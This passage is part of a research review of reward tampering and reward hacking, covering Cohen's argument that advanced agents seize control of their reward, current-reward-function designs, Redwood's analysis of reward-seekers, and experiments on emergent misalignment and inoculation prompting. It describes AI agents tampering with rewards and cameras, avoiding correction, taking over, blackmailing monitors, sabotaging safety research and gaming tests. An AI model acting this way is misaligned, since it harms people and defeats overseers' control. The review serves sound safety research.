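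The penalty works better if the agent discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999, honest work is worth 900 and tampering about −5. With a factor of 0.99999, tampering is again worth more, at about 99,000 compared with 90,000 for honest work. A fixed penalty can therefore deter an agent with a short horizon, but an agent with a long enough horizon will tamper however large the penalty is.

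### The number or what it stands for

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably think of tampering with its reward, even if it was trained on an accurate one. They study an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and find that it can never distinguish a message about the goal from what the message refers to.

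Michael Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that always accurately displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The example assumes that the problem of specifying what people want is completely solved.

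The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Its reward could be the number on the box (the *distal* hypothesis) or the number the camera records (the *proximal* hypothesis). Both fit the past equally well, as long as nothing has ever come between the camera and the box. To test them, the agent can put paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so the agent rejects the distal hypothesis.

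An agent that values its reward has a reason to control what the camera sees. An interviewer suggested that the agent would find it easier to hack its own computer than to take over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut the agent down, so hacking would be a poor way to get maximal reward forever. The agent therefore also has to stop people from interfering.

Even an agent that expects the maximum reward would keep trying to make that reward more secure. Suppose it expects a reward of 1, the maximum, every year for a million years, unless a disaster at the start would leave it with no reward at all. Reducing the chance of that disaster from one in a million to one in ten million raises its expected total by only 0.9, but it has no better use for its resources. Cohen expects it to use all the energy it can get to protect its reward, even against comets, and leave people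 none for growing food.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It does not consider the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
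5. Some course of action available to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can usually beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

### Disputed assumptions

Much of the disagreement is about the third assumption. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program, because "winning earns reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves a computer on Earth simulating the game. But an agent that acts in the wider world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

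The further ahead an agent plans, the less probable the proximal hypothesis needs to be for the agent to test it. Suppose a test reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit, and controlling the camera would add 0.1 per step if the hypothesis is true. With 100 steps left, the test is worthwhile only if the agent gives the hypothesis a probability above 10%. With a million steps left, any probability above one in 100,000 is enough.

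Designers might try to teach the agent that the camera is not what matters by holding up false numbers during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. But the agent could still conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen thinks it is worth studying whether enough measures like this could make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it.

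Turner objects to a premise behind all six assumptions, that the agent chooses its actions to maximise reward. Cohen replies that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent, one with a very strong initial bias towards the distal hypothesis. He also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

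The first reply helpfully turns a dispute about words into a question about what networks learn, but it doesn't show that networks lack the bias. The second reply is most convincing for agents that must discover new goals as they act. Cohen's example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another and has to watch the score to learn what counts as success. A model that receives no reward after training can't do this or run the test with the paper, and Cohen expects such models to be less useful for some tasks.

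The two arguments also cover partly different systems. Cohen's agent plans with a model of the world, while a 2023 note in Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use such a model.

The interviewers also raised the example of evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making most of them care about it directly. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people have actually led, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arise. This is a reason to expect training to produce reward-maximisers more reliably than evolution did, but only if developers use such an algorithm.

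Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It judges each plan by the most pessimistic hypothesis it considers plausible, so it tends to avoid plans unlike anything it has seen. He thinks the assumptions will probably hold by default, but that developers could deliberately build agents that violate them.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Designers could also change what the agent maximises. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine a design that they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary agent plans to collect whatever reward it will receive in the future, even if it has changed the reward function by then. A *current-reward-function* agent evaluates the same future with the function it has now:

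ordinary agent: sum of R(future state; reward function at that time)

current-reward-function agent: sum of R(future state; reward function now)

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. It can reach one diamond and two rocks, and it can also change its reward function so that rocks earn 1 too. The ordinary agent expects 1 per step if it leaves the function alone and delivers only the diamond, but 3 if it changes the function and delivers everything. The current-reward-function agent uses the original function to value the second outcome at 1 − 2 = −1, so it has no motive to make the change.

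*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a similar simulated grid in which the ordinary agent quickly learned to tamper. The current-reward-function agent did not, and it was much better at collecting diamonds, even though it received less reward. The researchers prefer this approach to isolating or encrypting the reward function because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get round most defences.

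The design works under three conditions. The agent must be able to consult its present reward function when it imagines a future. The function must score only the state of the world, not what the reward function will be. The function must also be private, so that changing it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

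An agent with no motive to change its reward function can still have a motive to protect it. In another version of the grid, the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks, and a user corrects it if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later actions avoids the user and gathers rocks. Another agent plans as if its current function will always guide it, so it has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds after the correction. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between these agents depends on whether designers care more about protecting the function from accidents or about being able to change it.

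For the foresighted agent, the function must also give no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

In a third design, the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about the intended reward. It has a reason to visit the user and no reason to falsify what it learns, provided similar conditions hold. It may still want more information than the user wishes to give, and could even interrogate the user by force. The design also depends on its designers correctly specifying how feedback relates to what the user wants.

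An agent that judges futures by its present reward function can still tamper with the information that the function receives. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a surveillance agent that is rewarded for low crime and blacks out its cameras so that it sees none. The present function would give that future a high reward. The 2019 paper treats this as a separate problem that needs its own design principles.

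A current-reward-function agent is closer to Turner's values-executor than to an intrinsic reward-seeker, because it wants what its current function describes rather than reward itself. Its designers still need an accurate function and a way to build the agent. A programmer can write the rule into a planning algorithm, but nobody writes a language model's aims directly. Everitt and colleagues don't address this problem because they limit their analysis to outer alignment.

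### Why reward-seekers might be safer

Cohen's agent tries to take control because it wants its reward to last. An agent that cares only about the current episode could overwrite its reward and not object to people switching it off the next day. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives this limited horizon as one reason reward-seekers, and fitness-seekers more generally, may be safer than schemers with long-term goals.

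Another reason is that many of them would take few resources to satisfy. A developer can easily set a number to its maximum, but cannot hand over the world's resources to an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. Suppose an agent believes there is a 99% chance that its developers will keep a promise of maximal reward, and that a failed takeover would earn it nothing. It then has a reason to attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 99%. An agent of modest ability should accept the promise, but a vastly superhuman one might not. Redwood Research expects that taking over will eventually become the most reliable way for sufficiently capable agents to secure even a reward that developers could easily provide.

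A reward that is easy to provide also has a disadvantage, because other people or AI systems can offer it too. An agent that helps its developers in exchange for a high score might help someone else disempower them for the same score.

Reward-seekers may also find it harder than schemers to work together. Copies of a schemer can share one long-term goal, whereas a reward-seeker working on one episode would report a copy working on another if that earned it more reward. This protection depends on how long the agent thinks its episode lasts. If the episode ends after one short task, the agent has little time to take over anything, but it might regard a whole deployment as one episode. Cohen adds that an agent limited to the next hour's rewards might be able to break the clock that ends the hour.

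Finally, developers are likely to notice a reward-seeker before it becomes dangerous, because it may not care if they catch it after the episode. This advantage can disappear if they train against signs of reward-seeking, because the training may only hide the motive or replace it with another. Redwood Research warns that developers in a race might accept this risk, because the alternatives are to deploy a visibly misaligned model or fall behind.

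A reward-seeker can do harm long before it is able to take over. It has a reason to do good work only where someone might check it, and safety research is harder to check than work on making models more capable. Its safety research might look thorough but contain serious mistakes, which could give developers false confidence in their plans.

A better reward helps directly with this problem. A reward-seeker only has to learn what the new grader rewards, so a small amount of training might redirect it. If it trusts its developers, describing the grader truthfully in the prompt might be enough. It would still want only the reward, but it would have to do better work to get it.

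### When no grader is present

It is still unclear what a reward-seeking agent would do when nothing will score its actions. Developers usually want a trained model to work in many places where nobody grades it. Even with a perfect grader, an agent that wants to help and one that wants reward earn the same reward in training, so their behaviour might differ only after grading stops.

Redwood Research is unsure what the second agent would do. It might behave as if it were still in training, because it cannot rule out that someone will grade it. An agent that wants only reward could do this even if it saw only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being graded, since it has nothing to gain in the other 999 cases. Its behaviour would then depend on which grader it imagines. If it also wants something else, even mildly, the other 999 cases might matter more to it than the chance of a reward.

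Once pursuing reward no longer makes sense, the agent might instead reflect on what to pursue and settle on a goal that its developers never tested. Redwood Research thinks this could be dangerous even if it happens rarely. Copies of a model may share memory or read one another's work, so one copy that adopts an ambitious long-term goal could pass it to others. The model's motives at the start of deployment would then be a poor guide to its later motives.

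Developers could reduce the uncertainty by continuing to grade and train the model after deployment. This gives a reward-seeker a reason to keep behaving well, but only while it expects the grading to continue and cannot take control of it.

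## How the approaches can be compared

Researchers have mostly tested remedies such as better graders and limits on optimisation in separate experiments, with different models and tasks, so the results can't be ranked against one another. A few experiments give the same model the same exploitable reward and change only the remedy. Of these, other groups have tried hardest to repeat the one on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

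### Misalignment that grows out of reward hacking

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley's group discovered the effect in 2025. The group fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

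In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a model that learns to hack its rewards changes in the same way. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), who repeated the work at AISI, describe the original set-up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The model first learned of three hacks, either from synthetic documents or from hints in its prompt. One of the hacks ends the program before any test has run. The model then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where the hacks worked.

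Afterwards the researchers gave the model six tests unrelated to those tasks. Three consist of questions about the model's goals, questions about alignment, and the open questions from Betley's work. Another is a coded offer to help the model escape its developer's control. In the last two, the model acts as an agent. In one, it can use blackmail to stop a monitoring system that would detect misalignment. In the other, it can invent a compliance violation by a human colleague because the scandal would expand its own role.

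The model that had learned to hack was strongly and consistently misaligned. Three remedies helped:

- **Preventing the hacks.** A penalty worked when the monitor that applied it knew for certain which attempts were hacks.
- **Safety training.** Training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones. More diverse safety training worked better.
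- **Inoculation prompting.** The researchers told the model during training that the hack was acceptable. It still learned to hack, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Anthropic has started to use this method in training Claude.

### Why inoculation is a useful test

The grader gives the same score to the same hack with or without the extra line in the prompt, yet the two models turn out differently. What a reward teaches must therefore depend on more than what it scores. This supports Turner's view that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Those computations include disregarding what the developers want when the extra line is absent, but not when it is present, because the model is then following instructions.

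A defender of better rewards can read the result differently. Inoculation changes the instructions to match what the grader rewards, which is roughly how Højmark and colleagues explain its effect. On this reading, the harm came from the mismatch between instructions and grader, which developers could have removed by fixing the grader instead. They would then also have a model that solves the tasks, whereas an inoculated model may only have learned to cheat in ways its instructions allow.

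Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, directly compared the two remedies, inoculation and patching the environment. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. Models that learned to hack without either remedy became more misaligned. Inoculated models hacked just as much but were about as well aligned as models that never learned to hack. Patching the environment so that the hacks failed also kept misalignment low.

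They also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents arguing that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. The model came to express this belief in every kind of test, even when challenged. Yet after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, while the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, all four would score higher than the other five only once in 126 times. So the context of a reward matters, but a model's stated opinion of hacking poorly predicts what it will learn from the reward.

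*Recontextualisation* is another way to separate the reward from the instructions. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), including Turner, describe it in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. They generate responses with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model as though it had written them in reply to a prompt that permits misbehaviour. This prevented models from learning to special-case incorrect tests, overwrite evaluation functions or flatter users, even though the flawed reward was unchanged. The result is the most direct evidence so far for Turner's claim that designers can get good behaviour from a reward that isn't robust, but it applies only to misbehaviour that they can describe in a prompt.

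### Attempts to repeat the result

Other open-model experiments have found less misalignment. Golechha and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) let their models discover hacks without telling them about any.

| Experiment | Models | Misalignment after learning to hack | Effect of inoculation |
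|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic model | Strong on all tests | Reduced it by 75–90% |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Clear increase | Kept it near the level of models that never hacked |
| Golechha and colleagues | Two Olmo and two gpt-oss models | Inconsistent, mostly on the two agentic tests | No clear benefit |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b | Almost none | Not tested |

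The third row is weak evidence against inoculation because Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on their smallest model, with one run each, and used a KL penalty that may itself have reduced misalignment. They also suspect that open models associate reward hacking with immoral behaviour less strongly than Claude does. MacDiarmid and colleagues think inoculation works by breaking that association, so it would have less effect on models where the association is weak.

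Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse of inoculation. Partway through training, they began telling a model that hacking was profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable, while continuing to reward it. If context determines what a model learns from a reward, rewarding forbidden behaviour should have made the model more misaligned. Its hacking dipped and then recovered, but its scores on the misalignment tests stayed near zero. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, although the model had already learned to hack before the warning was introduced, and it never mentioned the warning in its reasoning.

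### How inoculation can generalise badly

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can hide misalignment until a trigger appears in the prompt. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it call itself Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name. They then repeated the training with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, seven of the ten resulting models gave the name in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even telling the models never to adopt an unexpected character often brought the persona back.

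Riché and nielsrolf (2026) argue in *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* that an inoculated model learns to behave differently depending on whether the inoculation prompt is present. This would explain why, in a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani, the prompts that best prevented misalignment were also the strongest triggers of it when he reused them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a different prompt can also revive the behaviour, and does so more strongly the closer it is to the inoculation prompt in the model's internal activations.

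These results come from supervised fine-tuning, and inoculation in production differs in ways that seem to help. Misalignment under the original prompt was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written reasoning as well as answers reduced misalignment from 18.4% to 3.1%. Neither change eliminated it, and MacDiarmid and colleagues measured their 75–90% reduction without the inoculation prompt. A developer who relies on inoculation therefore has to test the model with prompts that resemble its training, including some that nobody would expect to be triggers.

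The method has practical limits too. Jose (2026), in *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, finds that complex traits need more specific prompts, which makes the method harder to use when developers have only a general idea of what they want to prevent. Anthropic adds that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

### Benchmarks of interventions

Emergent misalignment is only one problem with an exploitable reward, because developers also want the model to do its task. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from December 2025, measures both hacking and honest performance. It trains Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model can pass by redefining the function that runs the tests. Before this training, the model tried this in 0.09% of attempts. After training with no remedy for hacking, it hacked in about 79%.

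The researchers compared three remedies: penalising attempts that a monitor flagged, removing those attempts from training (*screening*), and inoculation. When the monitor was always right, penalties kept hacking near 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both also produced models that coded better than models trained without the loophole. With less accurate monitors, penalties prevented hacking more reliably than screening but harmed coding ability more, because they also penalised legitimate attempts.

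Inoculation did worse here than in the studies of misalignment. Some inoculated models seldom hacked once the prompt was removed, while others hacked almost all the time, and the prompt that protected best against hacking also reduced coding ability the most. The two results are compatible because this benchmark didn't measure broader misalignment, and MacDiarmid and colleagues didn't measure hacking without the prompt. But a developer who saw only one of them would misjudge the method.

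In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy did not reliably predict how well it worked. Monitors with random errors did at least as well as monitors that were equally or more accurate but had exploitable errors. This fits Christiano's condition that the agent must be unable to predict the grader's mistakes.

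Limits on optimisation have also done well in a shared test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty only to how the model processes the prompt, not to its responses. On three tasks, this kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, with equal or better accuracy. However, a remedy's effect can depend heavily on the task. Zhao and colleagues report that a retrospection step for coding agents reduced hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on one set of tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

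### What a fair comparison needs in theory

Turner and Shah disagreed about whether errors in a grader are worse than errors in an agent's values, but they had no common unit for measuring the two. Wang and colleagues define a *proxy gap*, the true reward of a response minus its proxy reward. One could define the same gap for an agent's values, but its average size would be misleading.

| Plan | True value | Grader's mark | Worth according to the agent's own values |
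|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The grader is wrong by 4 points on average, and the values are wrong by 6. Yet an agent that wants high marks from the grader picks C and loses 10 points of true value, while an agent that follows its own values picks A and loses nothing. This loss is a fairer measure than average error. It is the true value of the best available plan minus the true value of the plan the agent chooses, for a stated amount of search. It applies to both designs in the same way, and researchers can estimate it from an agent's choices without reading its values.

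The next requirement is a bound on the harm from slightly wrong values. Let V be true value and U the agent's own valuation, and suppose they differ by at most ε on every plan. If the agent picks the plan it rates highest, then

V(chosen) ≥ U(chosen) − ε ≥ U(best) − ε ≥ V(best) − 2ε

where "best" is the plan with the highest true value. If that plan is worth 10 and ε is 1, the agent's choice is worth at least 8. The proof works equally well if U is a grader's mark, which favours Shah. Turner needs a result that applies only to values. For example, he could try to show that an agent's values keep it from even considering the plans they badly misjudge, and continue to do so as it becomes more capable.

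The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues might also apply with the agent's values in place of the proxy reward. Suppose those values have a correlation of 0.9 with true value in ordinary behaviour, and the agent's later behaviour reaches a χ² divergence of 100 from it. The bound would then guarantee a true gain only if the gain measured by the agent's values exceeded 4.4 standard deviations. But developers can penalise divergence during training, whereas an agent acting on its own values decides how far to diverge. Developers also can't calculate the correlation without knowing the agent's values.

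Finally, a comparison needs a tested model of when reward-seeking emerges. Apollo Research's toy model predicts that it becomes common above a critical number of training environments. Yudelson and Ivanov's results are a first, rough check of this prediction. They trained models in varied environments that needed many different hacks, and reward-seeking increased mainly on tasks that resembled the training or had obvious scoring. They think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive. This is some evidence that variety does not have a strong effect, but nearly all the tasks were in software engineering, and nobody measured the skills and starting rates that the toy model needs. To test the prediction properly, researchers would measure those first, publish the predicted threshold, and only then train the models.

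### A proposed experiment

The following *factorial* design is this reference's own proposal. It combines every setting of each factor with every setting of the others, so researchers can see whether a remedy that works for a small policy also works for a large one.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Grader quality | An exploitable loophole; random errors at the same initial accuracy; no known errors |
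| Optimisation | Checkpoints after 100, 200 and 400 training steps |
| Policy size | 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, from one model family |
| Intervention | None; inoculation; a penalty on distance from the starting policy; both |

Each run supplies all three checkpoints, so there are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations to train, or 180 runs if each is trained five times. Repetition matters because a hack may dominate one run and never appear in the next. If two remedies are equally good and each is run three times, all the runs of one will beat all the runs of the other by chance in one comparison out of 20. With five runs each, that falls to one in 252. In *Steering RL Training*, a 200-step run with a 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on four processors. At that rate, the 60 runs with the smallest policy would need roughly 360 hours on one such machine, and the larger policies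 would need considerably more.

The starting models should have had no earlier reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, because models trained that way might already have learned to hack. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) chose models from late 2024 for this reason, and gave every remedy the same training budget. Researchers should also register their predictions in advance, as Canale did, and repeat at least part of the experiment on tasks other than coding.

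They would measure three things.

1. **True performance.** Each checkpoint solves new problems without a loophole, and a full set of hidden tests scores the answers. A second set of problems with the loophole shows how often it still hacks.
2. **The grader gap.** Researchers would measure how far each model sides with its grader against users, before training and after the last step. They should implant the necessary beliefs only in copies of the model, since Jose and Stastny found that synthetic documents can themselves cause misalignment.
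3. **Behaviour with no grader present.** The model does some tasks for which it has good reason to believe that nobody will reward or retrain it. Researchers examine the work later and keep that promise. They compare it with the model's graded work, and repeat the test with prompts that resemble the training, including the inoculation prompt and its opposite.

The third measure is the hardest to get right. When Golechha and colleagues told a hacking model that it was being evaluated, its misalignment fell more than when they told it to act ethically. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a model may behave better when there are signs that it is being tested.

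### What each position predicts

| Position | Predicted result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reward robust | Removing the loophole improves true performance at every policy size and keeps the grader gap small; other remedies then add little | Policies trained with the best grader still follow their grader over users, or do poor work when no grader is present |
| No fixed reward survives strong optimisation | With the loophole, true performance rises and then falls, and larger policies reach the peak sooner; a better grader only delays the fall | True performance levels off without falling, even for the largest policy after 400 steps |
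| The reward need not be robust | With the loophole, inoculated policies behave as well outside training as policies trained with the best grader | They go back to hacking under ordinary prompts, or their grader gap grows as much as without inoculation |
| Limit the optimisation | With the loophole, the penalty preserves most of the honest improvement, and one setting works for all sizes | A setting that protects the small policy fails for the large one, or only settings that prevent nearly all improvement are safe |

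If true performance never fell, that would only weaken the claim that such a fall is a practical danger at this scale. The theorems about full optimisation would still hold, because 400 steps may be nowhere near the optimum. A large grader gap under the best grader would refute the hope that a good reward is enough, but it would not refute Christiano's whole plan, since he expects to need separate work on inner alignment.

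The grader with random errors helps to separate the first two positions because its mistakes have no pattern for a policy to learn. If policies trained on it keep improving while those trained on the grader with the loophole get worse, developers should worry more about whether a policy can predict a grader's errors than about how many errors the grader makes.

The clearest way to test Turner's position against that of the defenders of robust rewards is to compare inoculated policies trained with the loophole to uninoculated policies trained with the best grader. Jose and Stastny made this comparison for one model and found little difference in misalignment. They did not measure the grader gap or how well the policies did their task.

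The same data could help with Shah's request for a problem that is much worse for one kind of agent than the other. Researchers could group the finished policies by grader gap, introduce a new flaw into the grader, tell every policy about it, and measure how much true performance each one loses. If Turner is right, the policies that optimise most for their grader's evaluation should lose far more than those that optimise for the task. If both groups lose about the same, Shah was right to doubt that changing an agent's goals avoids the need for accurate evaluation.
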